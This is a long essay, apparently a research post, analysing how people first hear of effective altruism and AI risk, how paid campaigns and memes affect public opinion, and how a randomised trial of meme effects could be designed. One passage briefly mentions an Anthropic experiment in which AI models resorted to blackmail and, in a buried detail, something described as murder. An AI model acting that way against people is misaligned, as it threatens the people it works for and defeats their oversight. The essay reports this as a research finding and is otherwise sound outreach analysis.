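In a comment on Leaf's *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* (2023), Rethink Priorities reported that more than 20% of the people in its awareness survey had first heard of effective altruism from an educational source, but only about 3% of EA Survey respondents chose an educational course. Perhaps many students hear about Peter Singer in a philosophy lecture and few go on to pursue effective altruism, or those who join credit something they found later. Either explanation could also apply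 to memes, but nobody seems to have published the share of the public that first heard of effective altruism through a meme.

Spending also affects the shares. A reader of *EA Survey 2022* noted that 80,000 Hours had spent $2.6 million on marketing in 2022, which a meme page run by volunteers could not match. A channel that brings in more people than another can therefore still bring in fewer per dollar or per viewer.

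Pulse also found that more Americans claimed to know of Sam Bankman-Fried (about 20%) than of effective altruism. In the first wave, nine people mentioned FTX when they explained what effective altruism was. All nine disliked the movement, and they made up over half of the informed respondents who did. The scandal may have been the only contact some of them had with effective altruism, though others may have already disliked it and found FTX a convenient example.

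Three people in the 2024 EA Survey first heard of effective altruism from articles about FTX or Bankman-Fried. A terrible first impression evidently doesn't put everyone off for good, contrary to what the strictest version of the case against mass outreach assumes. But we can't estimate from three cases how many people were put off.

### A first step that people forget

People who joined a movement may not remember how they first encountered it. Suppose 500 members answer a survey, and 200 of them first encountered the movement in a meme. Most of those 200 have since forgotten the meme or don't think it taught them anything, so they would name the friend, book or website that explained the idea.

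| Route | What really came first | What members name |
|---|---|---|
| Meme | 200 | 20 |
| Friend | 100 | 220 |
| Book or article | 100 | 150 |
| Website | 100 | 110 |

The survey would report that memes introduced 4% of members, when the true figure was 40%. Better memories would correct that error, but even then the 40% could mislead. If 180 of the 200 members introduced by memes would have heard about the movement from friends a month later, the memes added only 20 members. And if the same jokes convinced 1,000 other people that the movement was ridiculous, the survey would miss them.

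Leaf, which runs educational programmes for teenagers in Britain, provides an example of how much the results depend on how sources are counted. In 2023 it looked at written answers from 63 people aged 15 to 18 who had been offered places and said they already knew of effective altruism. It first chose a single source for each person, preferring whichever seemed to come first, then went through the same answers again and counted every source they mentioned.

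| Source | One source per person | Every mention |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 3 (5%) | 13 (21%) |
| YouTube or TED talk | 3 (5%) | 8 (13%) |
| Own search or research | 1 (2%) | 8 (13%) |
| 80,000 Hours | 1 (2%) | 3 (5%) |

When Leaf counted one source per person, friends and videos were equally common. Counting every mention put friends well ahead, with online searches level with videos. The numbers are small, and 13 of the 63 teenagers gave no answer that could be used in the first count. Both counts include only what the teenagers thought to write down, so neither would include a joke that one of them saw and forgot.

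Podcasts show how people can credit the most visible step in what led them to effective altruism. Of the 136 people in the 2024 survey who first heard of effective altruism on a podcast, about half named the one hosted by the writer Sam Harris. In 2020 Harris announced on the podcast that his company would pledge money through Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. A Giving What We Can staff member later commented that this had taken a lot of work behind the scenes. Listeners couldn't have known about that work and would naturally credit Harris.

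### Surveys of people working on AI safety

Comparable surveys of people in AI safety are fewer and smaller. In 2020 Open Phil, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed 217 people who were doing, or might later do, work aimed at protecting the long-term future. It asked how they first came across effective altruism or related ideas, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on existential risk. Another person played some part in 36% of these introductions and was central to about 26%. About 4% of respondents named a class at school or university, and about 2% named a podcast.

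The typical respondent first encountered the ideas at age 20, around 2015, and was recalling this five years later. Open Phil had asked its advisers to suggest promising people, so the sample leaves out almost everyone who lost interest. The sample is also too old to include anyone who discovered AI safety through the short clips of the past few years.

A later survey might have reached some of them. Coefficient Giving's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes a similar survey from 2023, whose respondents included employees of AI companies. In the survey closest to the question about memes, 70 people were asked which arguments about AI risk had persuaded them. One of its organisers mentioned it in a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, but offered to share the results only privately.

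The host of a podcast on AI risk research asked people interested in AI alignment how useful they had found 24 resources. Of the 99 who gave ratings, about half had watched Robert Miles's videos. Those viewers gave the videos an average of 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 4, about the same as the 2.6 that readers gave Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Conversations with researchers averaged higher, at 3.1.

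These ratings measure usefulness to people who were already interested, so they don't show who was converted. They also can't show much about memes, because the list contained no meme pages or social media accounts, and respondents rated only resources they had spent more than half an hour on.

### Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality

One of the best-known routes into AI safety and effective altruism is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction that Eliezer Yudkowsky published online in instalments between 2010 and 2015. Harry grows up with an Oxford professor who teaches him science, and he arrives at Hogwarts determined to use experiments to find out how magic works. The story is full of jokes at the expense of the original books, but it also deals with grief, and its hero wants to end death.

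In the 2024 EA Survey, 111 people said they had first heard of effective altruism from a book, and five of them (4.5%) named this book. Far more named William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* (29.7%) or Singer's *The Life You Can Save* (20.7%). Others mentioned it after choosing LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, so the true number is higher. Sleegers and Moss found that it also ranked next after Singer's books and *Doing Good Better* in 2022. The people Open Phil surveyed named it somewhat more often than EA Survey respondents did, so it seems to have been at least as important to people drawn to work on the long-term future.

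The story is entertainment, but it also explains how experiments can go wrong and why people fool themselves. Some readers went on from it to LessWrong and to effective altruism, so entertainment and serious argument can attract the same people. Humour and emotion don't prevent someone from taking ideas seriously later.

It is much weaker evidence for memes, because the story runs to more than 600,000 words, which take at least 40 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A joke in chapter 20 can depend on an explanation in chapter 5, and Yudkowsky has room to show Harry being wrong, whereas the shoggoth meme is a single picture. Length and tone can vary separately, although people arguing about memes often treat "short and funny" and "long and serious" as the only choices. The story is evidence that a long work can be funny and still make an argument.

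Wait But Why, a blog known for long posts with jokes and stick figures, is a similar case. Some of Open Phil's respondents came to these ideas through the blog's post on superintelligent AI, and others through its post on careers, which links to 80,000 Hours. Respondents credited the blog with introducing them about half as often as they credited Giving What We Can, which surprised the researcher who analysed the answers.

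Selection bias is a problem here too. People who will spend 40 hours reading a story in which a boy lectures his classmates on cognitive biases were probably already interested in such topics, so the story may have led them to a community they would have enjoyed anyway. Nobody has counted the readers who finished the story and enjoyed it but never thought about existential risk.

Researchers' rules for assigning credit can also hide a first step. Open Phil's researcher described a reader who picks up the story on a friend's casual recommendation, loves it and ends up spending a lot of time on LessWrong. The researcher would credit the story and not the friend, reasoning that anyone could have recommended it but only this story could have had that effect. The researcher admitted that this distinction might be a mistake. If a meme had sent the same reader to the story, the same reasoning would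 probably have left out the meme.

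## Paid campaigns and the rise in public concern

Advertising is one way to avoid the selection problem, because it can reach people who would never have looked for the message. In 2026, groups on both sides of the AI regulation debate spent heavily on ads.

On 9 February the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, launched Protect What's Human, a campaign for AI regulation. Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*, reported an $8 million advertising blitz, but FLI gave the sum as "up to $8 million" in its own announcement, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). The campaign began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with an initial six- or seven-figure budget for each state.

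The campaign mostly leaves out extinction and focuses on jobs and children. The announcement quotes Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Huxiu's Chinese article *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who Is Making Us Anxious About AI", 2026) describes the two main advertisements, which show children on bicycles, farmers, carpenters and young parents, with almost no technology.

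Safety groups also pay people who already have an audience. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), FLI has funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety, and its application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. A single paid collaboration with another YouTube channel got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

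Paid campaigns clearly get views, but Hank Green, the YouTube star behind SciShow and the best-known person to take ControlAI's money, was not persuaded himself. He said he took all sides seriously but added, "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'".

Opponents of strict regulation have more money. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts, and its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Huxiu reports that the group claimed more than $140 million in donations and pledges and had $51 million in cash in April 2026. A super PAC also spends on elections, so these sums aren't directly comparable with FLI's $8 million.

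Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the super PAC, pays influencers. WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* describes the lifestyle influencer Melissa Strahle posing in front of an American flag and telling her 1.4 million Instagram followers that the country should invest in "American-made AI". Huxiu, citing WIRED, reports a going rate of $5,000 per TikTok video. The campaign uses fear as well as optimism. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes talking points that China's progress endangers American jobs, privacy and security.

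A marketing company called Urban Legend seems to have run a less visible operation. Model Republic, a publication tied to an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, traced shortened links on X that all passed through the same tracking address. Its article *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports at least two dozen AI-related campaigns involving more than 80 influencers. Most of the articles they promoted defended chip sales to China, attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", or opposed regulation. Only three took a cautious line on AI. One post was labelled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI, but most gave no sign of being paid for. The evidence of payment is indirect and consists of the links, an old copy of Urban Legend's terms and an influencer's invitation to sign up. Urban Legend declined to comment.

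Under the terms, influencers earn a fee for each "conversion", which in marketing means an action such as a click, a sign-up or a donation. They earn as much for a click from a follower who already agrees as for one from a sceptic who changes their mind, and followers who already agree are probably much easier to find.

### What a hidden sponsor does to trust

On 5 September 2026, the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder released a video about being offered money to tell viewers that AI will kill us. According to Huxiu, a lobbying organisation offered a high fee but wouldn't disclose who was funding it. It had already written the script, which specified which papers to cite and how frightened to look, and it left little room for changes. Hossenfelder refused. She also said that other people were paying for optimistic messages, and that creators don't disclose most of these deals.

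Her account gives no clue who the funder was, so it isn't evidence against FLI, ControlAI or any other named group. It also describes only one offer, so it can't show how common such scripts are.

In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright gave the name "persuasion knowledge" to what people know about how others try to influence them. Someone who recognises an advertisement can ask what the advertiser wants and believe the message a little less. Strahle labelled her post as an advertisement without naming the sponsor, so her followers could tell that someone had paid for it but could not judge why. Without a label, viewers may mistake a script for the creator's honest opinion. That could make the video more persuasive, but only until they learn it was paid for, when they may start to distrust the creator's other videos as well.

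People can be persuaded even when they recognise the attempt. Velez and colleagues' chatbot was more persuasive when it argued openly than when it hinted. But its users had no reason to think a lobby group had paid for the arguments.

Hidden payment may be especially damaging to AI safety, because newcomers can't check the technical claims and have to judge whether the speaker is sincere. Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic had drawn more than 110 million views by 9 September, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Forlini (2026) counted over 150 million a day later. Elon Musk called it a "psyop". Huxiu found that no one had offered proof of this, though Coxon had polished the wording with friends and arranged for people to start sharing it. If the public knows that some groups pay for scripted messages meant to frighten people, anyone who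 would rather not believe an unpaid warning has an easy excuse to dismiss it.

### What 25,000 videos were about

Paid videos compete with everything else people watch about AI. In June 2026 the political scientist Andy Hall published *Memes > Doom*, which analyzed about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from that year, with more than two billion views in total. Hall's team searched for keywords related to positive or negative feelings about AI and transcribed the videos. Language models then sorted them by attitude and topic, with thresholds set using samples that people had checked by hand. The team called videos that use or embrace AI "adopter" content and critical ones "resister" content. Adopter videos outnumbered resister videos by about three to one. The table gives the main topics on each side, weighted by views.

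| Adopter topics | Share | Resister topics | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI memes and effects | 43% | Theft of creative work | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job losses | 13% |
| Education | 8% | General dislike of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

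The memes in the first row show things like dancing animals made with AI and have nothing to do with safety. If the three-to-one ratio also holds for views, videos about existential risk had about 2% of the total, or roughly 40 million views. Many of the most popular showed a famous figure such as Geoffrey Hinton giving a warning, as in the CNN clip of Stephen Hawking.

The 3 to 1 ratio is less reliable than the findings about topics. One reader objected that Hall classified creators' opinions rather than audiences' reactions, since people also watch videos they hate. Another doubted that a silly AI-generated clip counts as a positive opinion of AI. Without those clips, the ratio falls to about 1.7 to 1. The keyword search can also miss large channels whose titles don't use the expected words. The existential risk category has only about 40 million views, so including one missed video with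 ten million would increase its total by a quarter.

Some videos do reach that size. Drew Spartz of AI Species told an audience of creators that his video about the Anthropic experiment in which AI models resorted to blackmail flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get ten million views. The video itself stayed the same, so this is better evidence that platforms reward the more extreme version than a comparison of Coxon's post with earlier warnings is. YouTube might still have picked it up later for another reason, and the view count doesn't show whether people understood that the experiment was a simulation.

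### How worried are Americans?

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five other surveys that recruited people at random and found more negative than positive views in every one. Answers vary more when the questions are specifically about extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument.

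| Poll (2026) | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Pew, June | Growing use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited |
| Quinnipiac, September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| The Argument, May–June | Human extinction because of AI | 27% think it likely |
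| The Argument, May–June | Most important issues | 6% put AI in their top two |

The Quinnipiac answers add up to 73%, far more than the 27% who think extinction likely. The two results are compatible because people can be concerned about something they don't expect, as buyers of fire insurance are. Some respondents may also have meant only that extinction would be terrible.

Even voters who think extinction is likely seldom treat AI as a priority. In Jain's poll, 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, and only about 2% thought it likely and included AI. A campaign could therefore have plenty to do among people who already agree, by making them care enough to vote on the issue.

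Earlier surveys found milder feelings. In the early 2025 wave of Pulse, Rethink Priorities also asked people how much they worried about AI's effects on their lives and society. More than half answered "only a little bit" (37%) or "not at all" (19%). Worry had risen since 2023 but had barely changed since mid-2024. A randomly chosen adult in 2025 would have been more worried than one from 2023 about 57% to 59% of the time, and more worried than one from mid-2024 51% of the time.

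People who agreed with warnings about severe dangers also tended to agree with warnings about bias and privacy. This suggests that many people are uneasy about AI in general, whereas advocates often specialise in one danger. The correlation doesn't establish that worry about one harm causes worry about another.

### Did outreach cause the concern?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of the technology. Advocates who need donations also have a reason to say they changed public opinion. But the timing casts doubt on that claim.

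Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives the longest comparable series. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and the next three readings were 51%, 50% and 52%. Almost all of the rise happened about three years before Protect What's Human began, and in June 2026, four months after the launch, the figure was no higher than in 2023. Older forms of outreach may have contributed, because scientists' warnings were in the news in 2023, but so was ChatGPT, and an annual survey can't separate their effects.

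Concern about extinction did not rise steadily either. In April 2023 YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. By late 2024 the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs, even though campaigning had continued in between. The earlier poll asked two other questions first, which may account for some of the difference. YouGov reported that concern later rose again from its March 2025 level, and in September 2026 it published an article titled *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*.

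Public opinion does seem to have shifted recently, even if answers to Pew's broadest question barely changed. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that in a survey of 5,273 adults that October, more people than before worried that AI is moving too fast. Expectations of harm to the environment and schools rose sharply, and young adults drove the increase.

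The subjects people became worried about suggest that the data centres themselves are a more likely cause than the campaigns. FLI's launch announcement discusses jobs, children, privacy and healthcare but never mentions the environment. Energy and data centres were also a small topic in Hall's videos, with 6% of the resister views. People can object to a data centre being built near their home without having seen any videos about AI, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that data centres had become prominent in major races before the midterm elections.

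Fear for jobs is another rival explanation. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities in March 2026, up from 56% eleven months earlier. FLI's campaign had been running for only six weeks, in five states with about 9% of the US population. Even persuading every adult there who didn't already expect job losses would account for only about four of the 14 points. Layoffs are a more obvious cause, but only if they came before the poll. The Next Web (2026) reports that Meta and Microsoft cut 23,000 jobs on one day in April, citing their investment in AI. Those cuts could have affected only later polls.

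Politicians' statements may explain who became worried. In the Rutgers survey in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By September 2026, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The questions differ, but we would expect such a reversal if people took cues from their party's leaders, since President Trump has opposed slowing AI down. The Protect What's Human campaign does not obviously explain the reversal. Huxiu found that its recruitment page for creators repeatedly uses the words "hard work", "family", "faith" and "freedom", which does not suggest a campaign aimed mainly at Democrats. However, paid posts by right-wing influencers might have kept some Republicans from worrying.

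Coxon's post is the hardest case because it was both emotional social media content and a news event. AP-NORC interviewed people between 24 and 28 September, about two weeks after the post went viral. Respondents might have been reacting to the post, to the Anthropic safety researcher who publicly agreed with it, to the weeks of news coverage that followed, or to none of these. Pew surveyed its panel in late June and again in mid-October, so any question it asked both times would show whether opinion changed in between. Daily polling from August through early September would be better, because a jump on the 9th would point to the post, while a slow rise from August would suggest another cause.

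The natural way to evaluate FLI's campaign is to compare the five launch states with similar states that did not get the advertisements. Suppose support for AI regulation rises from 70% to 76% in the launch states and from 66% to 71% in the others. The launch states finish five points ahead, but they started four points ahead, so at most one point of the increase could be attributed to the campaign. Starting levels matter because FLI did not choose its states at random. FLI noted in its announcement that large majorities there already supported regulation and that several of the states were considering new laws. Debates in state legislatures also generate local news, which could account for even that one point.

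FLI's announcement describes no plan to measure such a difference. ControlAI reported its results to journalists as views, and Urban Legend counts clicks and sign-ups. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run opinion data on AI are rare, so outsiders who try to make the comparison later may have no earlier figures for those states.

The advertisements could have worked even if the national trend is flat. If FLI's campaign raised concern by two points and the industry's influencers lowered it by two, a national poll would show no change.

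## What a convincing test would have to measure

A randomised trial of real memes about AI risk could separate one campaign's effect from everything else people heard that month, which a national poll can't do. The trial would begin with a survey a few weeks before anyone saw a meme, with questions about AI mixed in among a dozen other subjects so that participants couldn't guess its purpose. The answers would distinguish newcomers from people who already think the danger is serious.

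Researchers would randomly assign people within each audience to see memes, a short emotional clip, a long video or essay, or unrelated content such as cooking posts. Each format needs many examples, because the result of comparing one brilliant cartoon with one dull film would depend more on those two items than on their formats. Researchers should draw the memes at random from what meme pages have posted instead of picking their favourites.

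A single sitting is still very different from following a page for months. Chmel, Kim and colleagues came closer to real life in *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025). They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and, from August to December 2024, encouraged some of them to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Some of these creators posted mainly about politics, while others posted mainly about topics such as food or fashion and only occasionally about policy. For comparison, one group received nothing, one received similar political messages by text and email, and one followed creators who avoided politics.

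Recommendations alone only modestly increased how much people watched, so the researchers offered some participants $20 for each of nine quizzes they answered correctly. The questions were about the creators' non-political posts. These participants watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator. Their policy views ended up about 0.1 standard deviations to the left of the views of people who followed non-political creators.

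The people who followed non-political creators moved to the right, probably because they spent more time on social media while right-leaning content was doing well. A trial of AI memes could have the same problem. Someone paid to follow a meme page will open the app more often and see other posts about AI, so the control group should have to follow an account too.

### Belief, understanding, trust and action

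The main question should be about extinction rather than AI in general. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, eight pages of warnings clearly worsened people's view of AI's effect on society, but the result on losing control of AI was inconclusive. A single question about attitudes to AI would not have shown that difference.

Researchers can ask people to rate their support for a position from 0 to 100 and also count how many cross the midpoint. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did both in experiments on British policy issues. Among people who initially opposed the position being defended, 48% supported it after a written conversation with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after conversations with various kinds of human persuader. Some people cross the midpoint whatever they see, because their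 answers vary from one survey to the next, so researchers need to compare the number of converts with the number in the control group.

To measure understanding, researchers could ask participants to explain in their own words why some people think AI could cause extinction. Raters would score the answers without knowing what each person had seen. Asking people how much they learned is not enough, because in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with people feeling they had learned a lot as accurate claims were.

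Written answers can also reveal misunderstandings that no one thought to ask about. Hou and colleagues had participants describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and those who had read the warnings described the chatbot in more human terms afterwards. The researchers call this evidence strong, but they call a slightly higher Bayes factor weak elsewhere. The Bayes factor here was only 2.7, meaning the data were 2.7 times as likely if the descriptions had changed as if they hadn't. Still, a meme that worried newcomers more by making them think chatbots have human motives would have poor fidelity, and only an open question is likely to show it.

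Trust matters because a newcomer who likes a joke but thinks its author is a crank may not read the author's other work. Participants in the creator experiment found creators who rarely discussed politics more informative and trustworthy. These creators probably also had a larger effect per political video, which is encouraging for approaches like ControlAI's sponsorship of a science show.

Finally, participants should have a chance to give money or effort. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. A test should measure more than one action, because the results can differ between them. In the experiment by Chmel and colleagues, following progressive creators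 shifted donations towards liberal causes by about ten percentage points but did not affect voter turnout or attendance at protests.

### Would newcomers have stopped to look?

Suppose researchers make newcomers look at a meme, and the share who come to think extinction is a real danger is two percentage points higher than in the control group. In an ordinary feed, perhaps one newcomer in four would stop to read the meme. If those people respond like everyone else, the average effect on all newcomers who have the meme in their feed is half a percentage point, so the forced-viewing test overstates it by a factor of four.

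The people who stop may also respond differently. Arceneaux and Johnson found that partisan television has less influence when viewers can choose what to watch. More choice means a smaller audience for news, and the people who want partisan news differ from those who don't.

*Persuading the Enemy* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues, 2019) combined assigned reading and free choice in one experiment. In it, 7,298 Americans said whether they would rather read an article from Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network. After some unrelated questions, they were randomly split into those who had to read an assigned article and those who could choose one. The Fox article opposed legalising marijuana, the MSNBC article supported it, and the Food Network article was about grocery shopping.

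Among people who couldn't choose what to read, those who would have preferred the food article were at least as easy to persuade as the news readers. Reading Fox instead of MSNBC made their views four points more conservative on a 100-point scale. The difference was three and a half points among people who preferred Fox, and smaller and statistically unreliable among those who preferred MSNBC. People who avoid a message may therefore be quite open to it. But of the half who could choose, 30% picked the food article and so saw neither argument. When the researchers tried offering several kinds of entertainment, still far fewer than a phone offers, so many people chose entertainment that continuing to do so would have made the study too expensive.

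An AI trial could work in the same way. Newcomers would look at a mock feed and mark what they would open. A week later, researchers would assign content to half of them and let the other half choose. This would give separate estimates of a meme's effect on newcomers who would have opened it and on those who would have skipped it. The first estimate is the relevant one for a meme page, while the second matters more to an advertiser who can buy a slot that is hard to skip. People don't always choose what they said they would, but researchers could use the free-choice half to measure how often this happens and calculate how far it might bias the results.

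### Hiding posts from some users

A platform could run the test without a mock feed. X, for example, could hide the posts of AI Safety Memes from a random 1% of the users who would otherwise have seen them, and record each time it did so. Researchers could then survey those users and a sample of the users who did see the posts. The platform's ranking would have selected both groups the same way, and the comparison would rightly include people who scroll past.

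However, a user in the 1% from whom the posts are hidden might still get the meme from a friend as a screenshot, which would make the measured effect too small. Hiding the posts from everyone in randomly chosen regions would reduce this sharing between groups, since many friends live near each other. But people in one region also share local news and politics, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand people from all over the country.

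Chmel and colleagues cite a series of experiments in which people deactivated Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp or X, or used an altered version. These changes affected political knowledge but had limited effects on attitudes. Because the experiments altered or removed much of what people saw, they can't isolate the effect of one kind of post. Outside researchers would need a platform's help to do that. An advertiser needs less help because it can randomly choose which regions get its campaign, though the Future of Life Institute's five launch states would have been far too few for such a test.

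### How many people?

Suppose half the control group thinks AI could cause human extinction, and researchers want to detect a rise to 53% among people who saw the memes. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

**(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.47] ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,350**

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real three-point rise. Each group therefore needs about 4,400 people. With four kinds of content and two audiences, the trial would need about 35,000 people in total.

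Surveying people before the trial can reduce the number of people needed. Much of the variation in their final answers reflects differences that already existed, and researchers can remove the part that the earlier answers predict. If the correlation between earlier and later answers is r, the required number falls to 1 − r² times the original. With a correlation of 0.7, that is 51%, or about 2,200 people per group.

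Newcomers' first answers have no predictive value if the survey allows only yes or no, because newcomers by definition don't hold the view at the start and will all answer "no." A scale from 0 to 100 avoids this problem because it distinguishes someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible from someone who is merely doubtful.

| Difference to detect | People per group | With an earlier measurement (r = 0.7) |
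|---|---|---|
| 50% against 53% | 4,400 | 2,200 |
| 50% against 51.5% | 17,400 | 8,900 |
| 53% against 54% | 39,000 | 19,900 |

The second row applies to a follow-up in which half of a three-point effect remains. The third applies to a comparison between two formats, one that raises belief by three points and one that raises it by four. Showing that a video works better than a meme takes far more people than showing that either one works.

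Some participants will also drop out. Velez and colleagues lost 19% over eight weeks, so researchers who want 2,200 people at the end of a similar period should start with about 2,700. Randomising by region requires a sample 11 times as large if just 1% of the variation in answers is between regions and researchers survey 1,000 people in each. The 4,400 becomes about 48,000, from 48 regions in each group.

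### How long persuasion lasts

*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) pooled 18 experiments that questioned people again about ten days later. On average, 44% of the original effect remained. Coppock had expected new information to last longer than reminders or party cues, because people may retain the information, whereas a reminder or cue only briefly makes them give more weight to something they already know. Messages that Coppock expected to last, mostly because they were informative, kept 58% of their effect, while those expected to fade kept 18%. Larger effects did not last longer than small ones, and no message without an initial effect developed one later, which is further evidence against a sleeper effect.

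The same cartoon could belong to either type, depending on who sees it. A joke about an AI executive who warns of extinction reminds believers of something they already know, but it may be how a newcomer first learns that such warnings exist. If Coppock's explanation is right, the cartoon's effect could last longer in newcomers, provided they understand it. No one has tested this with memes, but studies of other kinds of persuasion offer some guidance.

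*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) followed readers of five opinion articles for a month. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covers conversations about politics between British adults and an AI. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot that explained how Republicans think about environmental policy, and researchers measured how warmly the Democrats felt towards Republicans.

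| Source | What people received | Time since | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | Chat about the other party | 1 week | about 33% |
| Coppock | 18 experiments, average | 10 days | 44% |
| Velez and colleagues | Chat in favour of social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Coppock and colleagues | Opinion articles | 30 days | 50% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Political chat with an AI | 1 month | 36–42% |
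| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political chat with an AI | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political chat with a person | 5–10 months | 5% |

The effect of the opinion articles had already fallen to 52% after ten days, and it fell almost no further in the next three weeks. What remains after ten days may still fade later. Hackenburg and colleagues found that only 14% of the AI's effect on opinions was left after five to ten months. The effect on donations to Save the Children was undetectable after four and a half months. A trial of memes should therefore question people after about a month and again after six months.

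### A hypothetical meme against a hypothetical video

With these measurements, an organiser could compare formats by the minds they change, whereas quality-adjusted viewer-minutes count attention:

**people reached × share of newcomers × effect × persistence ÷ cost**

All the inputs in this example are invented. "Reached" means the meme appeared in someone's feed or someone started the video. The meme's effect is the half point from the earlier example, after allowing for newcomers who scroll past.

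| | Meme | Long video |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Share who are newcomers | 20% | 30% |
| Effect on those newcomers | 0.5 points | 4 points |
| Share of effect that lasts | 20% | 50% |
| Cost | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Lasting converts | 200 | 600 |
| Cost per lasting convert | $10 | $33 |

The video converts three times as many people, but the meme costs less than a third as much per convert. However, the video would be the better buy if newcomers made up less than 6% of the meme's audience, which is quite possible for a page full of inside jokes. It would also be the better buy if the meme's effect were below 0.15 points, if less than 6% of that effect lasted, or if the meme cost more than about $6,700, counting the hours spent on memes that nobody shared. Conversely, an organiser who used the two-point effect from forced viewing would put the meme's cost at $2.50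 per convert and conclude that it was 13 times as cost-effective as the video.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is per viewing. This favours memes, which can reach millions of people for almost nothing, though that reach helps only if it includes people new to the ideas.

The table also leaves out harm. An average effect from a randomised trial already counts people who became less worried about extinction, but not those who misunderstood the idea or decided never to listen to AI safety advocates again. Suppose each format does this to one newcomer in 1,000, and one such person cancels out one convert. The meme reaches 200,000 newcomers and puts off 200, which cancels out all its converts. The video puts off 30, leaving 570 converts at $35 each. The meme loses more at the same rate of harm because it reaches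 more newcomers per convert.

Rates this low are extremely hard to measure. The meme's lasting effect in this example is a tenth of a percentage point, and detecting that from a starting point of 50% would take nearly four million people per group. Only a platform could run an experiment that large. A trial with several thousand people could show that memes have a large effect, or rule one out, but it couldn't show that a very cheap meme was a waste of money.

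Yale News reports that Coppock and colleagues estimated that opinion articles cost between 50 cents and $3 per mind changed. They allowed for how many people were likely to read an article, but based their estimate of its effect on an experiment that assigned people to read it. People who find the article in a newspaper may already agree with it.

### Eight watch parties in Berkeley

An economics student at the University of California, Berkeley, who sits on the board of a campus AI safety group, proposed a much smaller study on Manifund. For $14,800, the student would hold eight 90-minute watch parties with ten people each, and record how well participants understood videos on AI safety and whether they wanted to know more. Three raters would score video transcripts and comments for accuracy and depth of reflection, and four experts would check the scoring rules. The student asked for no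 pay and planned to use the results to improve the estimates of viewer-minutes.

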